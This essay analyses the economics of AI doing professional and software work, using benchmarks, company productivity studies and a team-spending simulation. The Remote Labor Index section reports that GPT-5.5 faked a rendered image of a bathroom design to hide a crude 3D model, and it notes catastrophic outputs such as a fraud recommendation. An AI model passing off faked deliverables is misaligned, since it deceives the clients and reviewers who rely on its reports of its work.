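*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) includes the cost of review. It is OpenAI's test of professional work in 44 occupations, from nursing to property management. Experts with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work. On 220 of the tasks, other experts compared the AI's result with a professional's, without being told which was which.

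A professional needed an average of 404 minutes per task, or $361 at median wages. GPT-5's tokens cost 474 times less, or about 76 cents, and it finished 90 times faster. But an expert took 109 minutes to assess a result, which cost $86, and preferred GPT-5's version only 39 percent of the time. If the expert does the whole task whenever the AI's version is worse, the average bill is:

$0.76 + $86 + 0.61 × $361 = $307

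That is a saving of $54, or a cost ratio of 1.18 instead of 474. The speed ratio falls from 90 to 1.12. The table shows the cost ratios for four OpenAI models. A ratio below 1 means that using the AI costs more than not using it.

| Model | Expert prefers AI's version | Tokens only | One attempt, then a person | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
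| o3 | 35.2% | 480 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 | 1.18 | 1.63 |

GPT-4o had by far the cheapest tokens but was the only model that cost more than it saved. Trying it repeatedly nearly doubled the cost of the work because each attempt needed another $86 review.

The last column assumes that every new attempt has the same chance of success. Patwardhan and colleagues think this understates the AI's chances, since a person would correct the instructions between attempts. It could also overstate them, since second attempts usually succeed less often than first ones.

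Two other assumptions make the AI look worse than it probably is. The first is that review takes 109 minutes, which is how long graders took when they first saw a task, including reading the request and comparing versions. A manager who set the task would already know much of this. If review took 30 minutes, the bill would fall to about $245 and the ratio would rise to 1.5. The second is that every result that loses the comparison is worthless. When other experts rated a sample of GPT-5's losing results, they found only about 29 percent bad or catastrophic. Most of the rest were usable but weaker than the professional's version, and some were better. If only the bad or catastrophic ones need redoing, the average bill is about $151, and the professional's is 2.4 times as high.

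About 3 percent of the losing results, or roughly one task in 55 overall, were catastrophic, for example a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. If reviewers missed all of them, an average loss of about $3,000 each would wipe out the $54 saving per task. The calculation also leaves out the cost of reviewing the professional's work, which many employers would pay too, and the possibility that the professional's work is bad.

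GPT-5 dates from 2025, and the table shows how much a better model could save. A model that wins 80 percent of comparisons and uses $10 of tokens would reduce the total cost to $168, less than half the professional's $361, even though its tokens would cost 13 times as much as GPT-5's. But if review still takes 109 minutes, it costs $86, so even a free model that always wins can cut the cost by a factor of at most 4.2. Further savings would require faster review.

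### Whole freelance projects

GDPval's tasks come with full instructions and reference files. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is closer to hiring a contractor. It collected 240 finished projects, mostly from Upwork freelancers, including 3D models, floor plans, animated advertisements, audio editing and data analysis. The freelancers took a mean of 28.9 hours (median 11.5) and charged a mean of $632.60 (median $200).

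Each agent receives the client's brief and files and must deliver the finished work. Three people compare its version with the freelancer's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it. The share of projects accepted is called the automation rate. At the launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had six projects accepted, or 2.5 percent. These were worth $1,720 of a possible $143,991, so the agent succeeded mostly on cheap work. Typical failures included an eight-second video where the client had asked for eight minutes, and a house that changed appearance from one picture to the next.

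By July 2026 the best score had risen to 15.8 percent, according to *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* by the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation that runs the index with the data company Scale AI. Claude Fable 5 achieved this score by succeeding on 38 of 240 projects. The newsletter Import AI (2026) gives 16.1 percent because the first published result covered only 218 projects. *AI打工大排行* (新智元, 2026), a Chinese-language article, reports that US export controls had interrupted the evaluation and that the score would have been 14.6 percent if Fable 5 had failed all the missing projects.

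Better models account for only part of the rise from 2.5 to 15.8 percent. In the July tests, a second agent criticised each draft as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it. The agents also had up to 24 hours per project and more than 30 professional programs. They could spend up to $50 or $150 per project, compared with $30 in the earlier tests, according to the index's results page, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*.

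The Center for AI Safety hasn't published what the agents spent, but dividing the spending limit by the success rate gives the maximum token cost per accepted project.

| Agent or model | Tested | Projects accepted | Spending limit | Most an accepted project could cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | $30 | $1,200 |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% | $50 | $800 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% | $50 | $600 |
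| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | $150 | $950 |

Fable 5 succeeded about six times as often as the launch agent, but the cost ceiling fell by only a fifth. Actual costs are below the ceiling because the center set the limits so that most projects would finish within them.

A client could let Fable 5 try first and hire a freelancer if it failed. The index's reviewers took an average of 11.4 minutes to check the work, which costs $9.50 at $50 an hour. If Fable 5 used the full $150 of tokens, the average bill would be $692 ($150 + $9.50 + 0.842 × $632.60), 9 percent more than hiring the freelancer straight away. With $50 of tokens, it would be $592, a saving of 6 percent. Real clients would probably need longer to check the work, because the reviewers had a professional's finished version to compare it with.

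Asking an AI to do the checking doesn't solve this yet. The center built an automated judge and tuned it to match human verdicts on older models. The judge then accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25 percent, so people had rejected at least about 65 percent of the projects it approved. In one case, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom design, and only someone who opened the 3D model could see that the design was a crude, untextured block.

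### Longer tasks

AI seems likely to do worse on longer tasks. The evaluator METR's time horizon, a widely used measure of AI ability, is the length of task that a model can reliably complete, based on how long the task takes people. In GDPval, models also did best on shorter tasks, those that took professionals up to two hours, and their success fell steadily on longer ones.

In the Remote Labor Index, AI success rates were level or slightly higher on projects that took freelancers longer. The kind of work mattered more than the hours it took. Current models finish some digital art and coding that takes a person hours, but fail at jobs that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music or testing a game by playing it.

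If the success rate doesn't depend on length, expensive projects are the better ones to try with AI, because the expected saving on the freelancer's fee is the success rate times the fee. At Fable 5's 15.8 percent, that is $32 on a $200 project and $316 on a $2,000 one. A client who spends $150 on tokens saves money on average only on projects above about $950, before the cost of checking the work. The six successes at launch were worth about $287 each, so this estimate may be too favourable to large projects, but six is a small sample.

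Token costs also rise with task length. GPT-5 cost 76 cents on a GDPval task, or 11 cents per hour a professional would have needed. On the Remote Labor Index, the spending limit was $1.04 per freelancer hour at launch and $5.19 for Fable 5 in July. Actual spending may have been lower, but the limits suggest that AI companies' best models now need much more computing to do an hour of human work. Freelancers on the index earned about $22 an hour, so $5.19 is still cheap if the work is usable. At a 15.8 percent success rate, however, the cost could reach $33 per hour of accepted work.

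### Everyday work inside organisations

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress, tests models on its own employees' work. In February its researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over his tasks to AI, and it failed all of them. By October the top models were much closer. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded them by Epoch's staff standards on regular tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra averaged 65 percent. In November *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two newer models and four others, and none met the standard for an employee.

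An AI that scores 65 percent may cut the cost of a task by less than 65 percent, because a person still has to check and finish the work. Suppose an employee who costs $70 an hour needs three hours for a task, or $210. An AI produces a draft for $10, and checking it takes the employee half an hour, or $35. If finishing the draft takes 35 percent of the original time, the total is about $119. If the missing parts are the hard ones and finishing takes 80 percent of the original time, the total is $213, which is $3 more than if the employee had done the whole task alone.

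*AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found similar scores on 94 tasks from seven companies that use AI agents in their main business. The best combination, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, scored 64.41 out of 100. The same model scored 53.45 in OpenAI's Codex, so the software around a model can matter as much as the model. The paper also converts scores into the dollar value of the professional labour delivered. These figures help compare agents, but someone who buys a report that scores 64 still has to pay someone to fix it.

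### Counting rejected work

Token costs per attempt are misleading when most attempts fail. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead measured the cost of each usable result in *AutoDataBench*. They asked agents to write practice tasks for training other AI models, a job that companies usually give to experts. A usable task had to be new, work properly, and be neither too easy nor too hard, which meant that DeepSeek V4 Pro had to solve it one to four times in six tries.

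Each agent made 48 attempts of up to 45 minutes. The first four columns below are based on their results and September 2026 list prices, and the last adds an assumed $10 for a person to check each attempt.

| Agent | Quality score (of 100) | Usable results (of 48) | Tokens per usable result | With a $10 check per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 18.4 | 9 | $11.88 | $65 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17.7 | 10 | $27.69 | $76 |
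| Qwen 3.8 Max | 13.9 | 7 | $10.49 | $79 |
| GLM 5.3 | 13.0 | 9 | $18.69 | $72 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.7 | 5 | $4.81 | $101 |

The agents rank differently on quality and token cost. Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost the same, but a usable result from Sol cost 2.3 times as much. DeepSeek had the lowest score but also the lowest token cost per usable result. However, someone has to check nearly ten DeepSeek results to find a usable one, so Kimi becomes cheaper overall once a check costs more than $1.66.

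Luo and colleagues then gave Kimi K3 three hours per attempt instead of 45 minutes. It spent 3.4 times as much and produced 29 usable results instead of nine, so the token cost per usable result stayed about the same, at $12.62. They conclude that a bigger budget increases output but not efficiency. That is true of token costs, but if checking each attempt costs $10, the total cost of a usable result falls from $65 to $29, because fewer checks are spent on attempts that produce nothing usable.

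The study gives no price for the human work, so it can't show whether the agents are cheaper than the experts. Its costs also leave out some of the computing. DeepSeek V4 Pro had to try each task several times, and Claude Opus 5 judged the results in sessions of up to 40 minutes.

Software with automatic tests is at the other extreme. Kryukov and Petrov (2026), in *Agents on Rails*, ran Claude Fable 5.1 three times on each of 21 programming tasks in Ruby on Rails, a toolkit for building websites. It succeeded in 58 of the 63 runs. All 63 cost $75 in total, or $1.29 per success. Claude Opus 5 succeeded as often for $120, although its output tokens cost half as much as Fable 5.1's. A programmer paid $100 an hour earns $1.29 in less than a minute. Tests don't catch everything, so someone may still want to read the code, which would cost far more than the tokens.

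### GitHub's rewrite of its Copilot agent

The biggest recorded savings come from large software projects, where one engineer can direct agents for months. In 2026 GitHub used the Rust programming language to rebuild the software that runs its Copilot agent. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that the new version has more than 800,000 lines and took about three and a half months. One engineer, backed by a team, did most of the work with AI agents. The engineer put the AI bill at about $120,000, or roughly 15 cents a line, and estimated that the job would once have taken a team a year or two.

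The $120,000 covers only the AI. Estimating the labor cost requires assumptions, because the account gives neither salaries nor the size of the team. If an engineer costs GitHub $300,000 a year, including benefits and equipment, three and a half months of the lead engineer's time costs $87,500. If the rest of the team contributed as much as two more full-time engineers, that adds $175,000.

| | Cost |
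|---|---|
| AI bill | $120,000 |
| Lead engineer, 3.5 months | $87,500 |
| Supporting team (assumed) | $175,000 |
| Total | $382,500 |
| Team of five for one year | $1,500,000 |
| Team of five for two years | $3,000,000 |

On these assumptions, the rewrite cost about a quarter to an eighth of what it would have cost without AI. Labor made up more than two-thirds of that cost, so a discount on tokens would have reduced the total much less than a smaller team would have.

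The estimate of a year or two is weak because it comes from the engineer who led the rewrite, who works for a company that sells AI coding tools, and nobody did the project without AI for comparison. Still, it would have to be badly wrong to change the conclusion. The total of $382,500 pays for about 1.3 years of one engineer's work, while a team of five working for a year or two would put in five to ten. If a small team could have done the job in four months, the AI saved very little.

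Rewrites also suit agents unusually well because agents can compare the new program with the old one and fix the differences without asking anyone. A new product has no such reference. The bill also excludes the cost of fixing bugs that appear later and the time engineers will need to learn 800,000 lines of code they didn't write. And if GitHub would never have paid a team to do this for two years, it has spent an extra several hundred thousand dollars rather than saved $3 million, though the rewrite may still be a good purchase.

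### Why the answers differ so much

The comparisons above range from an AI whose tokens cost 5,172 times less than a professional's work to one that costs more than hiring a freelancer, partly because they count different things.

| Comparison | Person's price | AI's price | Review priced? | Rejected work counted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Fees charged | Estimated running cost | No | No |
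| GDPval | Reported hours at median wages | API bills | Yes | Yes |
| Remote Labor Index | Fees reported by freelancers | Spending limit only | No | Yes, through the success rate |
| AutoDataBench | None | List price, part of the computing | No | Yes |
| GitHub's rewrite | Lead engineer's estimate | Lead engineer's figure | No separate figure | Probably, within the total |

The price of human work varies a lot. Professionals in GDPval cost about $54 an hour, and the freelancers on the Remote Labor Index about $22. An agent that does an hour's work for $30 is therefore cheaper than the professional but more expensive than the freelancer. Some of the freelancers' fees are up to five years old, and Mazeika and colleagues didn't adjust them for inflation. In GDPval the wage hardly affects the result, because it sets the cost of both the work and the review. Doubling it would leave GPT-5's cost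 ratio at 1.18.

The choice of tasks matters as much. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both leave out work that depends on talking to clients or colleagues. Brand and Burnham (2026) conclude in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that even high scores on such tests wouldn't show that AI can take over a whole job. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut GDPval's instructions to 42 percent of their original length, GPT-5 did worse, and the AI's cost doesn't include the time someone needs to write the full instructions. Both tests are also built from work that a professional had already finished to a good standard, so they leave out cases where a freelancer misses the deadline or delivers poor work.

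SemiAnalysis built its GDPx test from fields where it expects the strongest models to be worth the most, such as chip design, cybersecurity and finance, and left out government and real estate. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise GDPval for picking occupations by their share of the economy, and argue that many tasks already can't justify the price of Fable 5.2. A test built from valuable tasks will tend to show bigger savings than a test of ordinary office work, so the more useful test for a buyer is the one closer to their own work.

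Most of these studies also calculate AI costs at list price, while many people use a subscription. On a fully used $200 Claude plan, which SemiAnalysis valued at about $8,000 of usage, $150 of tokens costs the subscriber $3.75. Letting Fable 5 try a Remote Labor Index project first would then cost $546 on average instead of $692, and would save 14 percent compared with hiring the freelancer directly. Most subscribers would save less because they leave part of their allowance unused. On a GDPval task, a subscription could save at most 76 cents of a $307 bill.

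## Do companies get value for what they spend on AI?

A company can save money on many individual tasks and still earn no more over the year. Suppose a team of ten engineers works 1,600 hours a month. Eight write changes to the product, at 6.4 hours per change, and the other two review those changes, at 1.6 hours each. The team can therefore write and review 200 changes a month.

An AI agent then halves the writing time. The eight writers could now produce 400 changes, but the reviewers still get through only 200, so the rest wait. The company gets no more finished changes for its AI spending until it moves people from writing to reviewing. With three or four reviewers, enough to balance the work again, the team could finish 333 changes. If one change in five has to be rewritten and reviewed again, that falls to 278.

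The value of the 78 extra changes depends on why nobody made them before. A sensible team does its most valuable work first, so it may have skipped these changes for good reason. If they are worth $100 each, they bring in $7,800, which is less than an AI bill of $8,000, even though the team makes 39 percent more changes. The team could instead stop at 200 changes and free up 448 hours. At $100 an hour, those hours are worth $44,800 if the engineers spend them on equally useful work, and nothing if they don't.

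### Trials with and without AI

In early 2025, METR measured how AI affects working time by having 16 experienced open-source developers complete 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, with AI allowed on a randomly chosen subset. Tasks took 19 percent longer when the developers could use AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). The developers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster, according to an O'Reilly article.

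The tools in that trial are long out of date, but the gap between belief and measurement is still a reason to distrust surveys. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), 82.3 percent of the developers who answered a survey said AI had made them more productive. In the same study's activity logs, the number of typed characters rose for both AI users and non-users.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. According to METR (2026), the ten who had also been in the first trial finished tasks 18 percent faster with AI, with an interval from 38 percent faster to 9 percent slower. The 47 new recruits were 4 percent faster, with an interval from 15 percent faster to 9 percent slower. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group's speed.

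METR thinks both figures are probably too low. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers admitted holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and others refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to report how long each task took. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the data and estimated a 6 percent speedup overall and 12 percent on the tasks developers expected AI to shorten substantially.

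A company needs a much smaller gain than that to cover its token bill. At Anthropic's August average of $13 per developer per active day, a developer who costs $100 an hour has to save about eight minutes a day, or under 2 percent of their time. METR's interval for the new recruits is 24 percentage points wide, so a trial of that size can't show whether a company gets its money back.

### Token spending and accepted code

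Companies' own records cover more people for longer. Most studies count pull requests, sets of code changes that a developer submits for colleagues to check and merge into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year, and the company did not limit their spending on tokens. The company supplied the data but had no part in the analysis.

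The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Between July 2025 and April 2026, the monthly Claude Code bill per developer grew by a factor of about 20, from $42 to $856, while pull requests per developer grew by a factor of 1.7. The token cost per pull request therefore rose from roughly $1.60 to $19.

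AI may not have caused the whole increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI with their coworkers' output in the same months. Their main estimate is that by April 2026 AI had multiplied a developer's output by 1.46, though the true figure could be as high as 2.09, the full increase. These estimates imply that AI added 14 to 23 pull requests per developer that month, at $37 to $61 of tokens each. A developer who costs $16,000 a month and submits 21.2 pull requests costs about $755 per pull request, so the extra ones look cheap if they are worth as much as the old ones.

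He and colleagues tested whether developers were gaming the target. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers weren't splitting their work into smaller pieces. New features and bug fixes increased at least as fast as routine maintenance. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. The developers therefore probably did more real work, but these checks don't show whether customers wanted it.

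Review became the bottleneck, much as in the example of the ten engineers. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. The company handled this mostly by letting AI do the reviewing. The share of pull requests that a person looked at fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39 to 21 percent. Merged changes weren't reversed more often, which is somewhat reassuring, though counting reversals misses code that works but will be hard to maintain.

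The gains were also uneven. The heaviest quarter of users submitted about three times as many pull requests as before, average users submitted 5 to 26 percent more, and light users submitted no more. Heavy use may be partly a result of being productive, so light users who are told to spend more can't be expected to gain as much. Adopting AI raised output by 44 percent in code repositories created since 2022. In older ones the gain was 12 percent, which could be due to chance.

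*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026), a Microsoft study, estimated that engineers who took up Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot agent in January 2026 merged 24 percent more pull requests over the next four months than they otherwise would have. These engineers already had older AI tools, so the gain is on top of whatever those provided. Microsoft sells AI tools and owns GitHub, which makes one of the two products in the study. The study mentions that token spending can reach millions of dollars a year but doesn't compare Microsoft's spending with its output.

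| Study | Sample | Measure | Effect of AI | Source of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, returning developers | 10 developers | Time per task | 18% less (38% less to 9% more) | Randomised trial |
| METR, new recruits | 47 developers | Time per task | 4% less (15% less to 9% more) | Randomised trial |
| He and colleagues | 564 developers with enough data, one company | Pull requests per month | 46% more at April 2026 usage | Company records, outside analysts |
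| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | Early adopters at Microsoft | Merged pull requests per day | 24% more (14.5% to 33.7%) | AI vendor |

Other results are weaker. *Equal Access, Unequal Gains?* (2026) describes a two-year study of 703 code repositories at NAV IT, a Norwegian public-sector organisation. He and colleagues cite the study as finding no significant change. Earlier field experiments with 4,867 developers found a 26 percent increase in completed tasks, according to *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026), but those tools mostly suggested code as people typed. Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, reported in July 2025 that AI assistants had raised developers' output but not their companies' productivity. This is also vendor data, and a finding like that helps to sell measurement software.

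### Anthropic's 45-fold increase

Anthropic, which sells AI, has published one of the largest figures of any company for growth in its engineers' code output. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 26 October, is the prospectus for its planned sale of shares. According to the amended version, as reported in 金融界's Chinese-language brief *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September, and the average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

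The two figures are consistent only if Claude's share is well above 90 percent or if the figures count different things. If Claude wrote exactly 90 percent, the remaining 10 percent would be 4.5 times as much as each engineer contributed in 2024, and engineers have probably not increased their own writing that much. If the human part stayed level or shrank, Claude would have to be writing about 98 percent or more.

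A 45-fold rise is good evidence that writing code no longer limits how much of it Anthropic can add, and that the engineers use the company's product heavily. It is poor evidence of how much more useful their work has become, because the amount of code can grow without the product improving. GitHub's rewrite of its existing Copilot agent, for example, took more than 800,000 lines. Agents also tend to write longer changes. At the company that He and colleagues studied, lines changed per developer rose about 2.2 times by their estimate, and pull requests about 1.8 times.

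The figure also can't be used to calculate a return, because that requires knowing the cost. Anthropic pays what its tokens cost to produce, while its customers pay list price, so it can profitably use agents for jobs that wouldn't be worth the price to a customer. That advantage disappears when computing is scarce, because every token an Anthropic engineer uses is one the company can't sell.

A company could count the tasks verified as solved per dollar of computing, instead of the tokens its staff use. *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (2026) simulates a firm that ranks its staff by one measure or the other. Verified tasks may still not be worth doing, but counting them per dollar at least doesn't reward an engineer for spending more to get the same result.

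### A simulation of how much to spend

Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, suggested in March 2026 that an engineer paid $500,000 should use at least $250,000 of tokens. Nvidia's sales depend on people using tokens. In October, *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (Herbold, 2026) tried to work out the best amount using a computer model of a software team. Nobody has yet checked its results against real teams.

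The model takes five groups of inputs:

- **The project's speed.** Between 3 and 1,000 new features arrive each week. The middle values, 12 and 75, come from data on open-source projects.
- **The developers.** Junior, mid-level and senior developers cost $100,000, $150,000 and $250,000 a year and differ in speed and in how many bugs they introduce.
- **The agents.** An agent builds a feature for $2.28, $3.80 or $7.60 of tokens, at the prices of Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5. The dearer agents introduce fewer bugs. A pessimistic setting combines the weakest agent with a price of $76.
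- **The cost of bugs.** A major bug that reaches users costs $25,000 in a simple web app, $300,000 in a large company's system and $7 million in something like a medical device.
- **Technical debt.** This is the accumulated mess in the code, which slows agents down and makes them introduce more bugs.

Each simulated week starts with the developers' time. They spend it first on talking to each other, then on supervising agents, reviewing design proposals and helping agents that get stuck. Only the remaining hours go into coding. Developers and agents then build features and introduce bugs, and tests and reviews catch some of the bugs. At each release, the bugs that nobody has fixed reach the users. After two simulated years the model calculates:

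cost per feature = (cost of escaped bugs + salaries + tokens) ÷ features finished

Herbold combined the inputs into 432 scenarios. For each, a search program tried about 20,000 team designs, kept those that delivered at least 98 percent of the features, and picked the cheapest.

Herbold's model assumes that each supervised agent takes 2.5 hours of a developer's 40-hour week, which limits a developer to 16 supervised agents. Running eight leaves 20 hours for other work. In some scenarios, good documentation can cut supervision by 34 or 40 percent, which raises the limit to 24 or 27 agents. If each agent actually took five hours to supervise, these limits would halve. Agents that review code, audit security or tidy up the code need no supervision in the model.

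In the model, one agent can build 178 features a week, so the ceiling rarely matters. A developer who uses agents and works ten hours a week can keep up with 75 new features. At the company He and colleagues studied, developers with unlimited tokens each managed about 44 pull requests a month, so the model probably greatly overstates how productive agents were this spring.

In the median scenario, the cheapest team spends 32 cents on agents for every dollar it spends on developers. For a developer on $150,000, that is $48,000 a year, less than Huang's half but far more than the $10,300 a year that He and colleagues' company was spending per developer by April. I wouldn't use the 32 cents as a budget. It is the midpoint of a grid that weights an extreme project with 1,000 features a week the same as an ordinary one, so different scenarios would give a different midpoint. In some of the fastest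 scenarios, agents cost over 100 times as much as the developers. In a typical scenario, the simulation also couldn't distinguish about 62 team designs from the best one.

The savings depend heavily on how good the agents are. The table shows the cost of the best all-human team divided by the cost of the best team with agents, so a figure above 1 means agents save money.

| Agents | 3 features a week | 12 a week | 75 a week | Scenarios where agents save money |
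|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, cheap | 0.81 | 0.89 | 4.70 | 56% |
| Medium | 1.71 | 3.20 | 15.08 | 88% |
| Strong, expensive | 2.18 | 5.66 | 23.79 | 99% |
| Weak, very expensive | 0.74 | 0.88 | 2.10 | 44% |

Strong agents are better value despite their price because bugs that escape detection cost more than tokens. The best teams spend 61 percent of their agent budget on finding bugs and only 28 percent on building features. That conclusion depends on how many bugs agents introduce, a figure Herbold took from benchmark scores and calls optimistic.

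The model also assumes that a company wants every feature that arrives and values them all equally, so it can be used to find the cheapest way to deliver a fixed amount of work, but not to judge whether that work is worth doing.

### Slow organisations or satisfied customers

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on the abilities of the models. On that view, a company can be buying tokens long before it has reorganised to profit from them. They compare this to the computers that companies bought from the 1970s to the 1990s, which paid off only after a delay and alongside new skills and ways of working.

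Their data partly support this. Announcing the target barely changed output, and the company had to rebuild its review process to absorb the extra code. But the average gain didn't grow steadily with time. It was 1.32 times after three months of use, 1.27 after six and 1.41 after nine, and how much a developer used the tools mattered more than how long they had had them. The argument is also hard to disprove, since a company with no returns can always say that it hasn't finished adapting. It would be more convincing if reorganised companies earned more from the same tools than other companies did, but the two studies of pull requests can't test that because each covers a single company.

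The opposing argument is that buyers have already shown what AI is worth to them. Willison pointed out in May that large companies were paying full list price for coding agents, and he took their complaints about the bills as a sign that the price was about right. Anthropic's filing adds some support, since the company had 11,900 customers spending more than $100,000 (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*).

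Spending on AI shows that a company values it only if the company knows what it is getting, and several large customers didn't. Uber and ServiceNow ran through their annual AI budgets early, and ServiceNow couldn't readily see who was spending the money or on what. Some of Meta's staff ran agents to climb a leaderboard, which created demand but no value. Uber's chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said that about 25 percent of the company's code commits had come through Claude Code in one quarter, but that the link to more useful features for customers "is not there yet".

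These companies mostly cut back on AI without stopping. Uber set a monthly limit of $1,500 per tool, and the number of its employees using the most advanced tools still quadrupled. A company that behaves like this probably thinks the first few hundred dollars per person are well spent and doubts that the last few hundred are. Total sales at list price include both, so they don't show how much of the spending companies consider worthwhile.

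A company can reasonably buy a little AI without proof that it pays off, because the break-even point is low. Anthropic's corporate customers spend under $75 a month on the average user who doesn't write code, according to Rijo, and an employee who costs $70 an hour recovers that by saving a little over an hour a month. No company could detect such a small gain in its accounts, so the lack of a measured return is little evidence that there is none. That reasoning doesn't apply to an engineer who uses up Uber's limit on two tools, which costs $3,000 a month, or 19 percent of the engineer's $16,000 monthly cost. A gain large enough to cover that should be visible in what the team delivers.

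Renewals will be a better test of value than first purchases. Large customers tend to sign for a year, and OpenAI moved its existing Enterprise customers to list prices in April 2026. Many of them will have to decide by spring 2027 whether to renew, with a year of bills to look at.
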